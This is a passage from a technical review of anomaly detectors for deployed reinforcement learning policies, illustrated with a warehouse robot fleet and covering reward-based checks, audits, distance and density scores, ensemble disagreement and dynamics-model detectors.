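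The experiments used 3,000 to 10,000 reference episodes per task, though 300 gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah. The warehouse fleet makes 300 runs in a fraction of a day. However, the method assumes that every episode has $T$ steps, and deliveries would vary in length, so engineers would first have to align the runs, for example by distance travelled. The same mathematics works for any number the robot records throughout a run. Applied to motor current, it would detect a change in energy use, which does not necessarily mean worse deliveries.

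### Checking what a robot has used so far

An ordinary value function predicts how much reward an agent will collect from its current state. In *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020) instead predict how much the agent should already have accumulated when it reaches that state. Their example is a drone that moves among four places, one of which has a charger. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and an anticlockwise move 1%. If the owner returns from a trip and finds the drone with far less charge than is normal for its location, something has probably gone wrong.

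The drone needs to store only one running total, the reverse return:

$$\bar{G}_t = R_t + \gamma(S_{t-1})\,\bar{G}_{t-1}, \qquad \bar{G}_0 = 0$$

Here $R_t$ is the energy used in the last move. The factor $\gamma$ is 0 at the charger, which wipes out everything before the last charge, and 1 elsewhere. The detector learns the normal distribution $\eta_s$ of this total for each location $s$. It then reports the share of that distribution that lies outside a small window around the observed total:

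$$1 - \eta_s\big([\bar{G}_t - \Delta,\ \bar{G}_t + \Delta]\big)$$

In the test, the drone flew 10,000 normal steps and then 10,000 with a fault. In one version, a bad engine used an extra 2% of charge on half the steps. In the other, a navigation fault made the drone choose clockwise moves 90% of the time instead of 10%. The reported value rose after both faults.

The results were weaker for a simulated robot arm, where the reported value was above 0.8 and the risk of false alarms was higher. This is because the formula can give normal readings high scores. If normal consumption at a location is spread evenly between 0 and 20%, a window of one percentage point on either side of a reading contains a tenth of it, so a normal reading scores 0.9. The score is therefore a poor guide to the probability of a fault, and engineers would have to compare it with its usual value at that location. Zhang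 and colleagues concede that simple heuristics outperform their method on these tasks, and offer it as a proof of concept for devices with little memory.

In the warehouse, the accumulated quantity needn't be the training reward. It could be the battery charge used, which a gauge can still measure after deployment. A robot with a dragging wheel will probably have used too much charge by the time it reaches aisle 12. A robot with an ageing battery probably will too, so a technician would have to tell the two apart.

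### Rewards that appear only sometimes

Many systems observe only some of their rewards. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) models this situation as a monitored MDP. The environment produces a reward at every step, and a second process, called the monitor, shows the agent either that reward or the symbol $\bot$, for "unobservable". (This monitor is unrelated to the one that looks for anomalies.) The monitor has its own state, such as whether a supervisor is in the room, and its own actions, such as asking for feedback, which may carry a penalty.

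A reward counts towards the agent's total even when the agent can't see it. In one example, the agent stands in a corridor with a small coin near the left end and a large one at the far right. It can see what the coins are worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button, since the agent earns the reward either way. But many learning algorithms start with high estimates for untried actions and lower them when the rewards are disappointing. An agent using such an algorithm goes to the nearer coin, doesn't see its reward, has no reason to change its estimate, and goes there again.

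Replacing $\bot$ with zero causes another error. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with their plant-watering robot in a simulated room of 10 by 10 squares. The robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet plant, and lost 0.2 for asking to see the reward. With zeros in place of hidden rewards, watering a dry plant appeared to earn 0.8 points with feedback and 0 without it, when it actually earned 1 without it, so the agent never stopped asking for feedback. A second agent ignored every step with a hidden reward, but it still asked for feedback whenever it watered. A third used a neural network to estimate the hidden rewards and learned to water without asking.

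A warehouse log can mislead in the same way if it records missing rewards as zeros. Suppose staff check one delivery in ten, and the software writes zero for the others. The average delivery reward then looks like 9.5 points instead of 95. If staff start checking two in ten, the average doubles, although the robots are no better. For collisions, the zeros make the robots look better than they are, because a robot with a dead bump sensor appears never to hit anything. The log should therefore mark a missing reward as missing and record who or what could have observed it.

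An agent may never be able to observe some rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with a choice among three actions. One leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and one to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never observe the outcome of the last. Their algorithm adds a bonus of the form $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ to the estimated reward of an action whose reward the agent has observed $N$ times, which encourages it to try neglected actions. For a reward that never appears, the bonus would never shrink, so the algorithm assumes the lowest possible reward instead, and the agent in the example chooses the gold. Because this assumption alone could make the agent stop searching too soon, the algorithm also sets aside some steps purely for finding rewards that are hard to observe. It learned faster than its predecessor on about four dozen small test problems, and Kazemipour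 and colleagues proved a bound on how much experience it needs.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling extended the approach to problems with too many states to list. Their network could generalise from states with visible rewards to states without them, and the agent came close to the best policy even where the data were insufficient to identify it. However, the network sometimes extrapolated wrongly, which made the agent behave badly. To address this, they trained several reward models and optimised the policy for the ones under which it performed worst.

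All of this work concerns how an agent learns, and a frozen policy has stopped learning. The work doesn't supply an alarm or a false alarm rate, but it helps show the limits of monitoring. If rewards are never observable, every policy is optimal for some reward function that fits the data. A fleet with no outcome checks is in this position. Its operators can use logs to detect that something has changed, but they can't establish that the deliveries are good without further assumptions.

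### Estimating the reward with a model

If the real reward is unavailable, engineers can estimate it with a reward model, a network that they train on recorded states, actions and rewards, perhaps from the simulator. They then run the model on the deployed robot, and a low predicted reward raises an alarm. The estimate must remain valid in the conditions that the monitor has to flag.

Whether predicted rewards reveal a fault depends on what the fault changes. Worn brakes bring the robot too close to a shelf, but this sometimes happened in training too, so the model can predict a low reward. A heavy box that crushes the goods beneath it is harder to detect. If the model learned that arriving at a packing station earns 100 points, it will probably predict 100 points even when the goods are crushed. A displaced camera may make the robot appear to be at the station when it isn't. Training several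 models and measuring their disagreement can give some warning, but not when the models all make the same mistake.

When nobody recorded a reward, it may be possible to infer one from behaviour. This is inverse reinforcement learning, and Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to detect unusual journeys. They assume that a person takes a route $\tau$ with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward:

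$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} r_\theta(s,a)\Big)$$

A network $r_\theta$ learns to give higher rewards to recorded routes than to artificial ones. After training, a step with an unusually low inferred reward counts as a possible anomaly. The tests used GPS records of people and taxis. For ten people, the anomalies were mostly other people's journeys. For the taxis, they were trips of more than 50 minutes, shortened so that detectors couldn't identify them by length. The method outperformed the older detectors it was compared with. In one case, the score fell during a detour and recovered on the usual route home.

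One problem with applying this to the warehouse is that the inferred reward describes what the recorded robot tends to do, including its bad habits. An operator who has the original training rewards should fit a model to those instead.

The other is uncertainty. Oh and Iyengar estimate the reward with ten network outputs, and one version of their method raises an alarm only if the outputs roughly agree. This rule avoids some false alarms, and it improved precision in their tests. On a deployed robot, though, the outputs are most likely to disagree in conditions unlike the training data, so the rule could suppress the alarm when the operator needs it. Oh and Iyengar also suggest passing uncertain cases to a person, which suits a safety monitor better.

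### Scoring decisions by imitation

*OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) uses no rewards. It trains a network to predict the actions in normal runs, and treats how strongly the network predicts each action as an estimate of how good that action is. It uses these estimates to compute two scores for each stretch of a run.

The first, action optimality, is the gap between the network's rating of the chosen action and its highest rating. If the network rates driving straight on highest, at 5, and reversing at −2, then reversing has a gap of 7. The second, sequential association, measures how steadily the estimated value of the state rises over time, as it should when a robot gets closer to its goal. It is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the value rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. An off-the-shelf method then draws a boundary around the pairs of scores from normal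 runs and treats anything outside it as an anomaly.

The results depended heavily on how varied normal behaviour was. Wang and colleagues report $F_1$ scores, which combine recall (the share of anomalies found) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). $F_1$ was at least 98% for LunarLander (the simulated spacecraft landing), about 80% for taxi routes in Chengdu, and 40% to 46% for ships off Australia. The method found 64% of the detours in the ship data, but only 29% of its alarms were correct. Since 9.1% of the trips were anomalous, this implies a false alarm on about one normal trip in six. The same rate in the warehouse would mean more than 600 false alarms a day. Wang and colleagues also tuned every method for the best $F_1$, which requires labelled anomalies that a new deployment may not have.

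Action optimality may also miss many physical faults when the policy is frozen. The warehouse robot keeps the same policy when its brakes wear out, so it still makes its usual choice in each state, and a network that has copied those choices will detect little wrong. The exception is when the copy and the original react differently to an unfamiliar state. In LunarLander, by contrast, one group of anomalies came from a different, less capable agent, whose choices differed from the normal ones. Sequential association is more promising for physical faults because it should fall when slipping wheels stop the robot from making progress, whatever it chooses. However, it would also fall during a long but legitimate reversal out of a blocked aisle.

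The justification for a steady rise is narrow as well. Wang and colleagues prove that the rise occurs for an optimal policy in an environment without random events, provided the rewards meet a condition. That condition holds, for example, when every step carries the same penalty until the agent reaches the goal. A robot that waits for a pedestrian doesn't meet these requirements.

### Auditing a random sample

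An audit replaces the missing reward with a person's judgement of a few runs. The warehouse could draw 50 of its 4,000 daily runs at random and have someone open the parcels. This reveals a broken vase whatever the cause, so the check stays valid under a new floor, a heavier load or a policy that routinely makes mistakes, which isn't true of a reward model or a copy of normal behaviour. The auditors have to inspect the goods rather than the robot's log, because a sensor fault may also corrupt the log.

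Suppose that normally 95% of runs succeed, and that the team wants to notice a fall to 85%. It should expect 2.5 failures in a normal sample of 50 and 7.5 in a bad one. If runs fail independently with probability $p$, the probability of six or more failures is

$$P(X \ge 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{50}{k} p^k (1-p)^{50-k}$$

For $p = 0.05$ this is about 4%, the false alarm probability of one audit. For $p = 0.15$ it is about 78%, the probability of detecting the fall. Moving the threshold by one failure makes a large difference:

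| Alarm at | False alarm probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more failures | 10% | 89% |
| 6 or more failures | 4% | 78% |
| 7 or more failures | 1% | 64% |

With daily audits and a threshold of six, the team would investigate a false alarm about once every 26 days. Two audits would have about a 95% chance of detecting the fall. Each day of delay leads to about 400 more failed deliveries, and an audit is far too slow for a fault that could injure someone.

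Smaller problems are easy to miss. A fall to 90% triggers the alarm in only 38% of audits. If the auditors overlook one failure in five, the chance of detecting the fall to 85% drops from 78% to about 56%. Failures may also come in groups, as when one spill blocks several robots, which would make false alarms more likely than the formula implies.

The sample has to include nights, quiet aisles and runs on which no detector raised an alarm. If auditors inspect only the flagged runs, they can learn how many alarms were justified, but not how often the fleet fails.

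Even a good audit provides little information about any single robot. If one of the 200 fails on every run, the fleet's success rate falls by less than half a percentage point, and there is only about a 22% chance that the day's sample includes that robot. To find it quickly, the operator needs a signal from every robot on every run. Detectors that learn normal states, decisions and movements without rewards are meant to provide that signal.

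## Modelling normal states and normal decisions

A team could train a program to recognise a dragging wheel by recording many examples, but this works only for faults the team has thought of and can stage. To catch other faults, the detector has to learn from normal runs alone. Müller and colleagues describe this as the usual approach in anomaly detection. Records rarely come with a label for how abnormal they are, so researchers train a network to score how normal each one looks. The result depends heavily on which runs they recorded.

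### Choosing the normal runs

Two weeks of warehouse logs contain 56,000 deliveries and 168 million steps, but each step adds little information because it closely resembles the one a tenth of a second earlier. Logs from March also miss the summer heat and the rush before Christmas, so a few days from each season would add more than another two weeks in March. The runs should also include old and new robots, full and nearly empty batteries, and the damp floor by the loading doors, provided the operator counts these as normal.

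Whether failures that occur under normal conditions belong in the normal data depends on the alarm's purpose. They belong there if the alarm is supposed to detect changed conditions, but not if it is supposed to warn that a delivery is going wrong. Sentinel, a failure monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for a real robot. The warehouse could do the same only with deliveries whose outcome someone has checked. If one delivery in 20 normally fails, auditing 50 runs a day would provide about 665 successful runs in two weeks.

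Data assumed to be normal can also contain unnoticed faults. Say a vibration sensor reads 10 on average on healthy robots, with a standard deviation of 1, and 20 on robots with a failing bearing. A reading of 20 is ten standard deviations above the healthy average. But if a tenth of the recorded data comes from robots with failing bearings, the average rises to 11 and the standard deviation to about 3.2, so a reading of 20 is less than three standard deviations above the average. Robust statistics, such as the median, reduce this problem by relying on the bulk of the data. In this example, the median rises only to about 10.1.

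If one of the 200 robots has a failing bearing, the average and standard deviation barely change, and its readings are still about eight standard deviations from the average. A more flexible detector that scores each reading by how common such readings are can do worse. It would rate a 20 about as normal as a healthy robot's 13.3, because the log contains 280 runs with readings near 20. Comparing the robots with one another before fitting a detector would probably reveal the faulty one.

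### Keeping three sets of runs apart

The team needs normal runs to fit the detector, to calibrate it (find out how high normal scores go), and to test it. Using the same runs for fitting and calibration can make the threshold too low. In an extreme case, a detector stores every normal reading and scores a new one by its distance from the nearest stored reading. Every stored reading is at distance zero from itself, so a threshold based on those scores would be zero, and practically every new reading would raise an alarm. Other flexible detectors have a milder version of this problem because they fit their training data better than new data.

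The test runs have to be separate too. If the team sets the threshold so that 1% of the calibration runs raise an alarm, the alarm rate on those runs will be 1% regardless of the rate in service. Only runs that played no part in any choice can give an unbiased estimate of the rate in service. Likewise, staged faults that the team used to pick a detector shouldn't reappear in its final test.

When the team divides the data into fitting and test sets, it should keep whole runs together, and preferably whole days, since all the robots share that day's temperature and stock. Shuffling individual steps could put step 500 of a delivery in the fitting set and the nearly identical step 501 in the test set. If the warehouse expects to buy more robots, the team should also leave a few existing ones out of the fitting data to find out how the detector scores a machine it wasn't fitted to.

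### When to build the detector and what it may read

Engineers can train the detector together with the agent, or fit it afterwards to runs of the frozen policy. Some signals, such as the disagreement among value networks described below, are available only if the designers planned for them before training. However, training data includes the agent's early mistakes. If a robot often drove into shelves during its first thousand episodes, a detector that treats all training data as familiar may not react when the deployed robot hits one.

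A detector fitted after the policy is trained models what that policy does in the real building. Engineers can replace the detector without changing the policy. They have to check it, and probably refit it, whenever they install a new policy version, because the new version may take corners differently.

The other choice is which data to model, and it depends on how much access the warehouse has to the policy. If a supplier delivers the policy as a sealed program, the warehouse can log only the observations that go in and the actions that come out. With slightly more access, it could also record the probability that the policy gives to each possible action. With full access, it can read the activations inside the network. Activations are much easier to model than raw images, because a camera image may consist of hundreds of thousands of numbers, which the network reduces to perhaps a few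 hundred that matter for driving. But a detector that uses only activations can't respond to anything the network has discarded, so a team with full access may still want a second detector on the raw sensors.

### Distance from the normal average

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings lies from its normal average, taking into account how the readings usually vary together. Mittag and colleagues use the squared distance as an anomaly score:

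$$z_t = (x_t - \mu)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (x_t - \mu)$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of readings at step $t$, $\mu$ is their normal average and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. The term $\lambda I$ adds a small amount to every variance. Without it, a one-millimetre difference between two position sensors that normally agree almost perfectly could produce a very large score.

With two readings and $\lambda = 0$, the formula becomes simple. Let $u$ and $v$ be the readings' distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Then

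$$z = \frac{u^2 - 2\rho uv + v^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

Suppose a wheel normally turns at 1 metre per second with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its motor draws 5 amps with a standard deviation of 1. Speed and current have a correlation of 0.9, because driving faster takes more current.

| Wheel speed | Motor current | $u$ | $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m/s | 6.5 A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.3 m/s | 3.5 A | 1.5 | −1.5 | 45 |

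Every reading in the table is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average, so separate limits on speed and current would miss the anomaly in the second pair. If speed and current jointly follow a normal distribution during normal operation, about 31% of pairs score above 2.4, but only about two in ten billion score above 45. A wheel spinning on a wet patch could produce the second pair, since little resists it.

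The method assumes that normal readings form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. But robots are parked some of the time and driving the rest. If half the speed readings are near zero and half are near 1.5 metres per second, the average is 0.75. A robot that keeps moving at that speed then gets the lowest possible anomaly score, even though no normal robot does this.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a detector called MDX that applies the distance to the agent's internal features. It developed from the Atari detector that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021. Both versions sort normal states by the action the agent chose and model each group with its own normal distribution. For an action $a$, the squared distance is

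$$D_a^2(s) = (f(s) - \mu_a)^\top \Sigma_a^{-1} (f(s) - \mu_a)$$

where $f(s)$ is the list of features for state $s$, and $\mu_a$ and $\Sigma_a$ are the mean and covariance of the features in that action's group. This should help with the parked robot, because states in which the agent waits no longer share an average with states in which it drives ahead. It does require a list of distinct actions. If the policy outputs exact wheel speeds, the engineers first have to group similar commands.

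The basic version uses a statistical test to raise alarms and assumes that the features follow Gaussian distributions. Another version uses a robust form of the Mahalanobis distance. A third uses conformal inference, which drops the assumption about the distribution and compares a new score with scores from held-out normal data. Zhang and colleagues tested MDX on classical control tasks, Atari games and simulated driving, with the same three kinds of abnormal observation as in 2021, and judged it effective against all three. Like the earlier tests, these are weak evidence that MDX can detect a physical fault such as worn brakes.

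### Density and reconstruction

Kernel density estimation doesn't assume a single cloud. It places a small bump on every normal reading $x_i$ and adds the bumps up, so that the total is high wherever normal readings are common:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_i), \qquad z = -\log \hat{p}(x)$$

Here $K_h$ is the bump, and its width $h$ is called the bandwidth. With a suitable bandwidth, the estimate has one peak for parked robots and another for moving ones, and a creeping robot's reading lies in the gap between them. If the bandwidth is too large, the bumps fill the gap. If it is too small, even a normal reading gets a high score unless it nearly matches a recorded one.

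Mittag and colleagues also warn that the method gets worse as the number of readings grows. Dividing the range of each reading into ten intervals gives 100 combinations for two readings and $10^{20}$ for twenty. The warehouse's 168 million steps would leave nearly all of the $10^{20}$ combinations empty, including many normal ones. Comparing each new set of readings with millions of stored sets, ten times a second, is also slow, so engineers would usually keep only a sample.

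An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Engineers train it on normal data only and use the squared reconstruction error as the score:

$$z_t = \lVert x_t - g(f(x_t)) \rVert^2$$

where $f$ now stands for the compression and $g$ for the rebuilding. Take the wheel again, with speed and current measured in standard deviations from their averages. A very simple autoencoder might compress the pair into a single number, roughly how hard the robot is driving, and rebuild both readings from it. This works for normal pairs because speed and current rise together. The fast wheel with the low current doesn't fit the pattern, and its reconstruction error is 45 times the normal average.

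The same autoencoder fails to flag a wheel that turns at 3 metres per second while its motor draws 15 amps. Both readings are ten standard deviations above normal, but they have risen together, so the autoencoder reconstructs them almost perfectly and the score is close to zero. The Mahalanobis score for this pair is about 105. Networks in real detectors are more complicated and less predictable far from their training data, but they carry a similar risk. Mittag and colleagues caution that a powerful autoencoder can reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs too well, and that the reconstruction error should not be read as the probability that something is wrong. Compressing the input to fewer numbers makes it less likely that the autoencoder will reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, but with too few it also reconstructs normal readings badly.

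### When the policy hesitates

Another group of detectors looks at the agent's decisions. Many policies give each available action a probability and then draw one at random. The entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided the policy is:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

If the robot can go ahead, left, right or back, and the policy gives "ahead" a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If all four are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum. A sudden rise could mean that the robot has reached a place where its training doesn't favour any action. Entropy takes little computation and requires only the policy's output probabilities.

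High entropy can also be harmless. When a pallet stands in the middle of a wide aisle, going left and going right may be equally good. A policy that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, four times the value above, even though either choice is fine.

Low entropy does not prove safety either. A policy can give "ahead" a probability of 0.99 in a flooded aisle, because ordinary RL training doesn't teach it to be less certain in conditions it has never met. Mittag and colleagues note that early research found image classifiers also gave confident answers to abnormal inputs. For some policies, entropy provides no signal. A deterministic policy has zero entropy in every state, and some policies for continuous actions add the same amount of randomness in every state, so their entropy is constant.

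### Disagreement among value networks

Some agents learn a value network, which estimates the return from each action. Designers can train several such estimators and measure how much their estimates disagree. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) uses this disagreement to detect unfamiliar situations.

They distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more data can't remove, such as whether a colleague will step into the aisle in the next minute. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience. It should therefore be higher in situations that training didn't contain, where nothing in particular makes several networks trained on the same familiar data give similar estimates. Five estimates of 88, 90, 91, 89 and 92 for driving ahead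 have a variance of 2, whereas 20, 95, 60, 110 and 40 have a variance of 1,120. Using this variance also deals with the pallet, because the estimates can all be 90 for both left and right even though the policy is undecided between them.

Training ten complete networks would take a lot of computation, so Sedlmeier and colleagues gave one network ten output heads that share two hidden layers. In some versions, each head learned from a random sample of about 70% of the data. Another version added the output of a fixed random network to the heads to keep them diverse where data are lacking. For comparison, they tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, and measured how much the network's answer changed over 40 or 80 repetitions.

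The agents learned either to reach a goal on the far side of a small two-room grid or to land the simulated spacecraft on a pad whose position varied. After training, Sedlmeier and colleagues moved the start and the goal, or the landing pad, further and further from their training positions. A perfect detector would raise an alarm on every step in a changed layout and on no step in the training layout. The detector raised an alarm when the agent's uncertainty exceeded the training average by more than one standard deviation.

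On the grid, the ten-head versions reached $F_1$ scores from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for a much larger one. In the landing task, the best score was 0.903. The dropout version was unreliable, with scores from 0.020 to 0.738 on the grid and from 0.280 to 0.484 in the landing task. The dropout version's reported uncertainty fell sharply between two of the grid layouts even though the agent performed worse. With the ten heads, uncertainty rose as the return fell. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that dropout may produce answers that are too similar, and may also reduce what the network can learn.

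Labelling partly explains the low score for the smallest change on the grid. That change moved the range of start positions one column to the right and the range of goals one column to the left. Each range was five columns wide, so 64% of the layouts labelled unfamiliar could also have occurred in training, and a good detector should have ignored them. The threshold is a more serious concern for the warehouse, because if uncertainty in familiar situations followed a normal distribution, about 16% of normal steps would exceed it, or roughly 480 steps in every delivery.

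The experiments changed where things were but not how they moved. If a heavier box doesn't alter the robot's observations at first, the ten heads receive their usual inputs and their outputs agree as much as usual. The heads also share their hidden layers, so their outputs can't reflect a difference that those layers discard.

### Plans that contradict each other

Sentinel combines two monitors, and the faster one checks whether a policy keeps to its plans. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* developed it for generative policies, which learn from human demonstrations and can produce many different action sequences. The experiments used one type, diffusion policies, trained without RL. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a plan.

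A robot's policy might plan the next 16 actions, carry out the first eight, and then plan 16 more. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments. If the policy can handle the situation and nothing unexpected happens, the two sets of actions should roughly match. If the plans keep switching between passing a pallet on the left and passing it on the right, the robot may drive into it.

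Comparing two single plans would be misleading, because a policy that considers both sides equally good may pick left one time and right the next without anything having changed. Sentinel's faster monitor, called STAC, therefore draws a whole batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old and new distributions over the shared moments. It adds these distances up as the run continues:

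$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\big(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of actions carried out before each new plan, $j$ is the number of times the policy has replanned by step $t = jk$, and $\bar{\pi}$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ are the old and new distributions for the actions that overlap. In the experiments, the threshold was the 95th percentile of the final sums in successful runs. Adding up the distances can reveal slight but persistent jitter, but it may also cause false alarms when a run is merely long, for example because the robot had to wait for people to pass.

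In one simulated task, two robots closed a box, and the policy succeeded with 41% of the boxes of unfamiliar sizes. STAC detected 99% of the failures and raised false alarms on 7% of the successes. A detector based on how much the sampled actions varied found only 28% of the failures. In a different task with several good ways to push an object, actions varied widely in both successful and failed runs, so the same measure couldn't separate them well.

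Three detectors compared the robot's observations with those in the normal runs and raised an alarm on every successful run with an unfamiliar box. These are false alarms for a failure monitor, but they would be correct for an operator who wants to hear about unfamiliar boxes.

STAC often misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong, because successive plans still agree. For example, a robot may put the parcel on the wrong shelf, or stop and keep planning to stay where it is. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC detected only 44% of them. Sentinel therefore also sends video of the run and a description of the task to a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. The combination detected 93%, with a 7% rise in the false alarm rate. The models date from 2024, and GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow to prevent a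 collision but fast enough to detect that a robot has stalled.

On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failed runs and raised one false alarm in ten successful ones. With only ten successful runs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The warehouse agent outputs one action at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare. The method could apply to an RL policy that samples whole sequences of actions, but the evidence so far comes from policies that imitate people.

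### Late readings

Nearly all these detectors have trouble with delayed observations. Suppose every reading reaches the robot's software one second, or ten steps, late. At step 500, the policy then receives the real readings from step 490. These are a normal combination of position, speed and current, so the Mahalanobis distance, the density estimate and the autoencoder each give the same score as they would have for step 490 without the delay. The same is true of the entropy and the disagreement among value heads when they depend only on the current observation. The delay therefore doesn't raise the scores, which helps explain why even the best detector in the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues did poorly on late readings.

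A real robot that steers by old readings may start to weave and reach positions that look abnormal, but by then the delay is already affecting its driving. Checking the age of each reading directly is better, and takes one line of code if the sensor attaches the time of measurement. Some systems attach the time of arrival instead, which makes a late reading appear fresh. The delay is then detectable only from how the readings relate to the robot's actions. For example, the robot brakes, but the reported speed stays the same for a whole second. A detector can use this only if it receives the command together with the readings that follow.

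## Modelling normal transitions and sequences

A detector has to learn what normally follows each action to detect, for example, that a robot has ignored a command to brake. Some detectors check one transition at a time, comparing each new state with the state and action before it. Others use a window of several steps, which helps with faults too slight to show up in a single step.

### Predicting the next state

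The detector in the 2023 paper by Haider and colleagues is called PEDM, for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. It works as follows:

1. Record normal runs under the frozen policy. Haider and colleagues used 50 episodes per simulated task and kept five of them aside for setting the threshold.
2. Train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. For each reading, the network gives a mean and a variance, so it can learn that some outcomes vary more than others.
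3. Train five such networks, each with different starting parameters and a different random resample of the data.
4. At every step in service, give the state and the action to all five networks and draw 200 possible next states from each.
5. When the real next state arrives, compare it with all 1,000 samples and use the smallest error as the anomaly score.

For a state with $d$ readings, the score is

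$$z_t = \min_{b,k}\ \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\hat{s}^{\,(b,k)}_{t+1,i} - s_{t+1,i}\right)^2$$

where $\hat{s}^{\,(b,k)}_{t+1}$ is sample $k$ from network $b$ and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the robot actually reached.

The variances account for randomness in the world, and using several networks accounts for gaps in the data. Because the score uses the smallest error, a transition counts as normal if at least one sample predicts it accurately. For the parcel that is equally likely to tip left or right, some samples should land near each outcome, so both get low scores.

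With enough samples, though, at least one will be close to any given outcome, including an abnormal one. Haider and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't observe it with 200 samples per network in tasks with 5 to 23 readings.

### A robot with twice the load

Suppose a 70 kg robot is carrying a 30 kg box, and someone puts a second 30 kg box on top. The robot is moving at 1 metre per second when its policy commands a braking force of 200 newtons. With one box, the total mass is 100 kg, and the robot slows by 0.20 metres per second in a tenth of a second. With two boxes, the total mass is 130 kg, and the robot slows by only 0.154 metres per second in the same time.

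In the first case, every normal run carried a 30 kg box, so all five networks predict a speed of about 0.80, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.01 because the floor and wheels vary slightly.

| Load | Speed after braking | Distance to the closest of 1,000 samples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.810 m/s | Usually under 0.0001 | Under 0.00000001 |
| Two boxes | 0.846 m/s | About 0.014 | About 0.0002 |

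The doubled load scores more than 10,000 times as high. (Only one reading is used here. With more readings, a sample has to match all of them at once, so normal scores are higher too.)

If the normal boxes instead weigh anything from 0 to 30 kg and no sensor measures them, the same braking command normally leads to speeds between 0.71 and 0.80. If all weights are equally common, a well-trained network predicts about 0.76 with a standard deviation of about 0.026. The overloaded robot's 0.846 is 3.2 standard deviations above that prediction, which is about where the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies. The closest sample may therefore well be very close to it, and the score may look normal. The warehouse's order records may contain the weight of the box, and giving the networks this weight would make the prediction narrow again.

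At a steady speed, a heavier robot moves much like a lighter one, so high anomaly scores will appear mainly when the robot speeds up, brakes or turns.

Haider and colleagues tested severe disturbances such as heavier or lighter bodies, altered actions and an outside force. PEDM's average AUROC on the four tasks ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, compared with 0.49 to 0.92 for a detector that measured the distance to the nearest normal states without using actions. The gap was widest in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole. The policy corrected the disturbances so well that the pole stayed in familiar positions, and the change was detectable only in the response to each action. For disturbances of about 1%, PEDM was close to chance, with averages from 0.47 to 0.58.

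When Nasvytis and colleagues retested PEDM on two of these tasks, it was worst at detecting severe changes in mass. It scored 0.90 for these changes in CartPole and only 0.56 in Reacher, a simulated arm, compared with at least 0.94 for every other severe disturbance. The warehouse team therefore can't assume that PEDM will detect an overloaded robot and should test PEDM with real boxes.

### Disagreement between dynamics models

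Ensemble disagreement uses similar networks but doesn't compare their predictions with the real outcome. The version in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* trains several networks to predict the next state. The score is the standard deviation of their predictions, averaged over the readings.

For the braking robot, suppose the five networks predict speeds of 0.798, 0.799, 0.800, 0.801 and 0.802. Their standard deviation is about 0.0014. After someone adds the second box, the networks still receive a speed of 1 metre per second and the same braking command, so they make the same five predictions. The score therefore stays the same whether the robot slows to 0.80, slows to 0.846 or doesn't slow at all. It can rise only later, if the extra load brings the robot into situations where its training data were sparse.

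Haider and colleagues also tested a related score, the variance of all PEDM's samples. Its AUROC was 0.49 in CartPole and 0.48 in Reacher, compared with 0.96 and 0.89 when the score was the smallest prediction error. They suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in abnormal states.

Disagreement does have one advantage over prediction error, because it is available before the robot moves rather than only after the action has had its effect. If the networks disagree strongly about what a command will do, the system could hold the command back.

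### Rebuilding the next state

Prashant and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder to judge transitions. It is "conditional" because it uses the previous state $s_1$ to help rebuild the new state $s_2$, and "variational" because it compresses each state into a probability distribution instead of a fixed set of numbers. The model doesn't receive the action separately, since a deterministic policy always takes the same action in $s_1$. It should rebuild a transition accurately if the training data contained many similar ones, and badly if the state is rare or the environment responds differently than it did in training.

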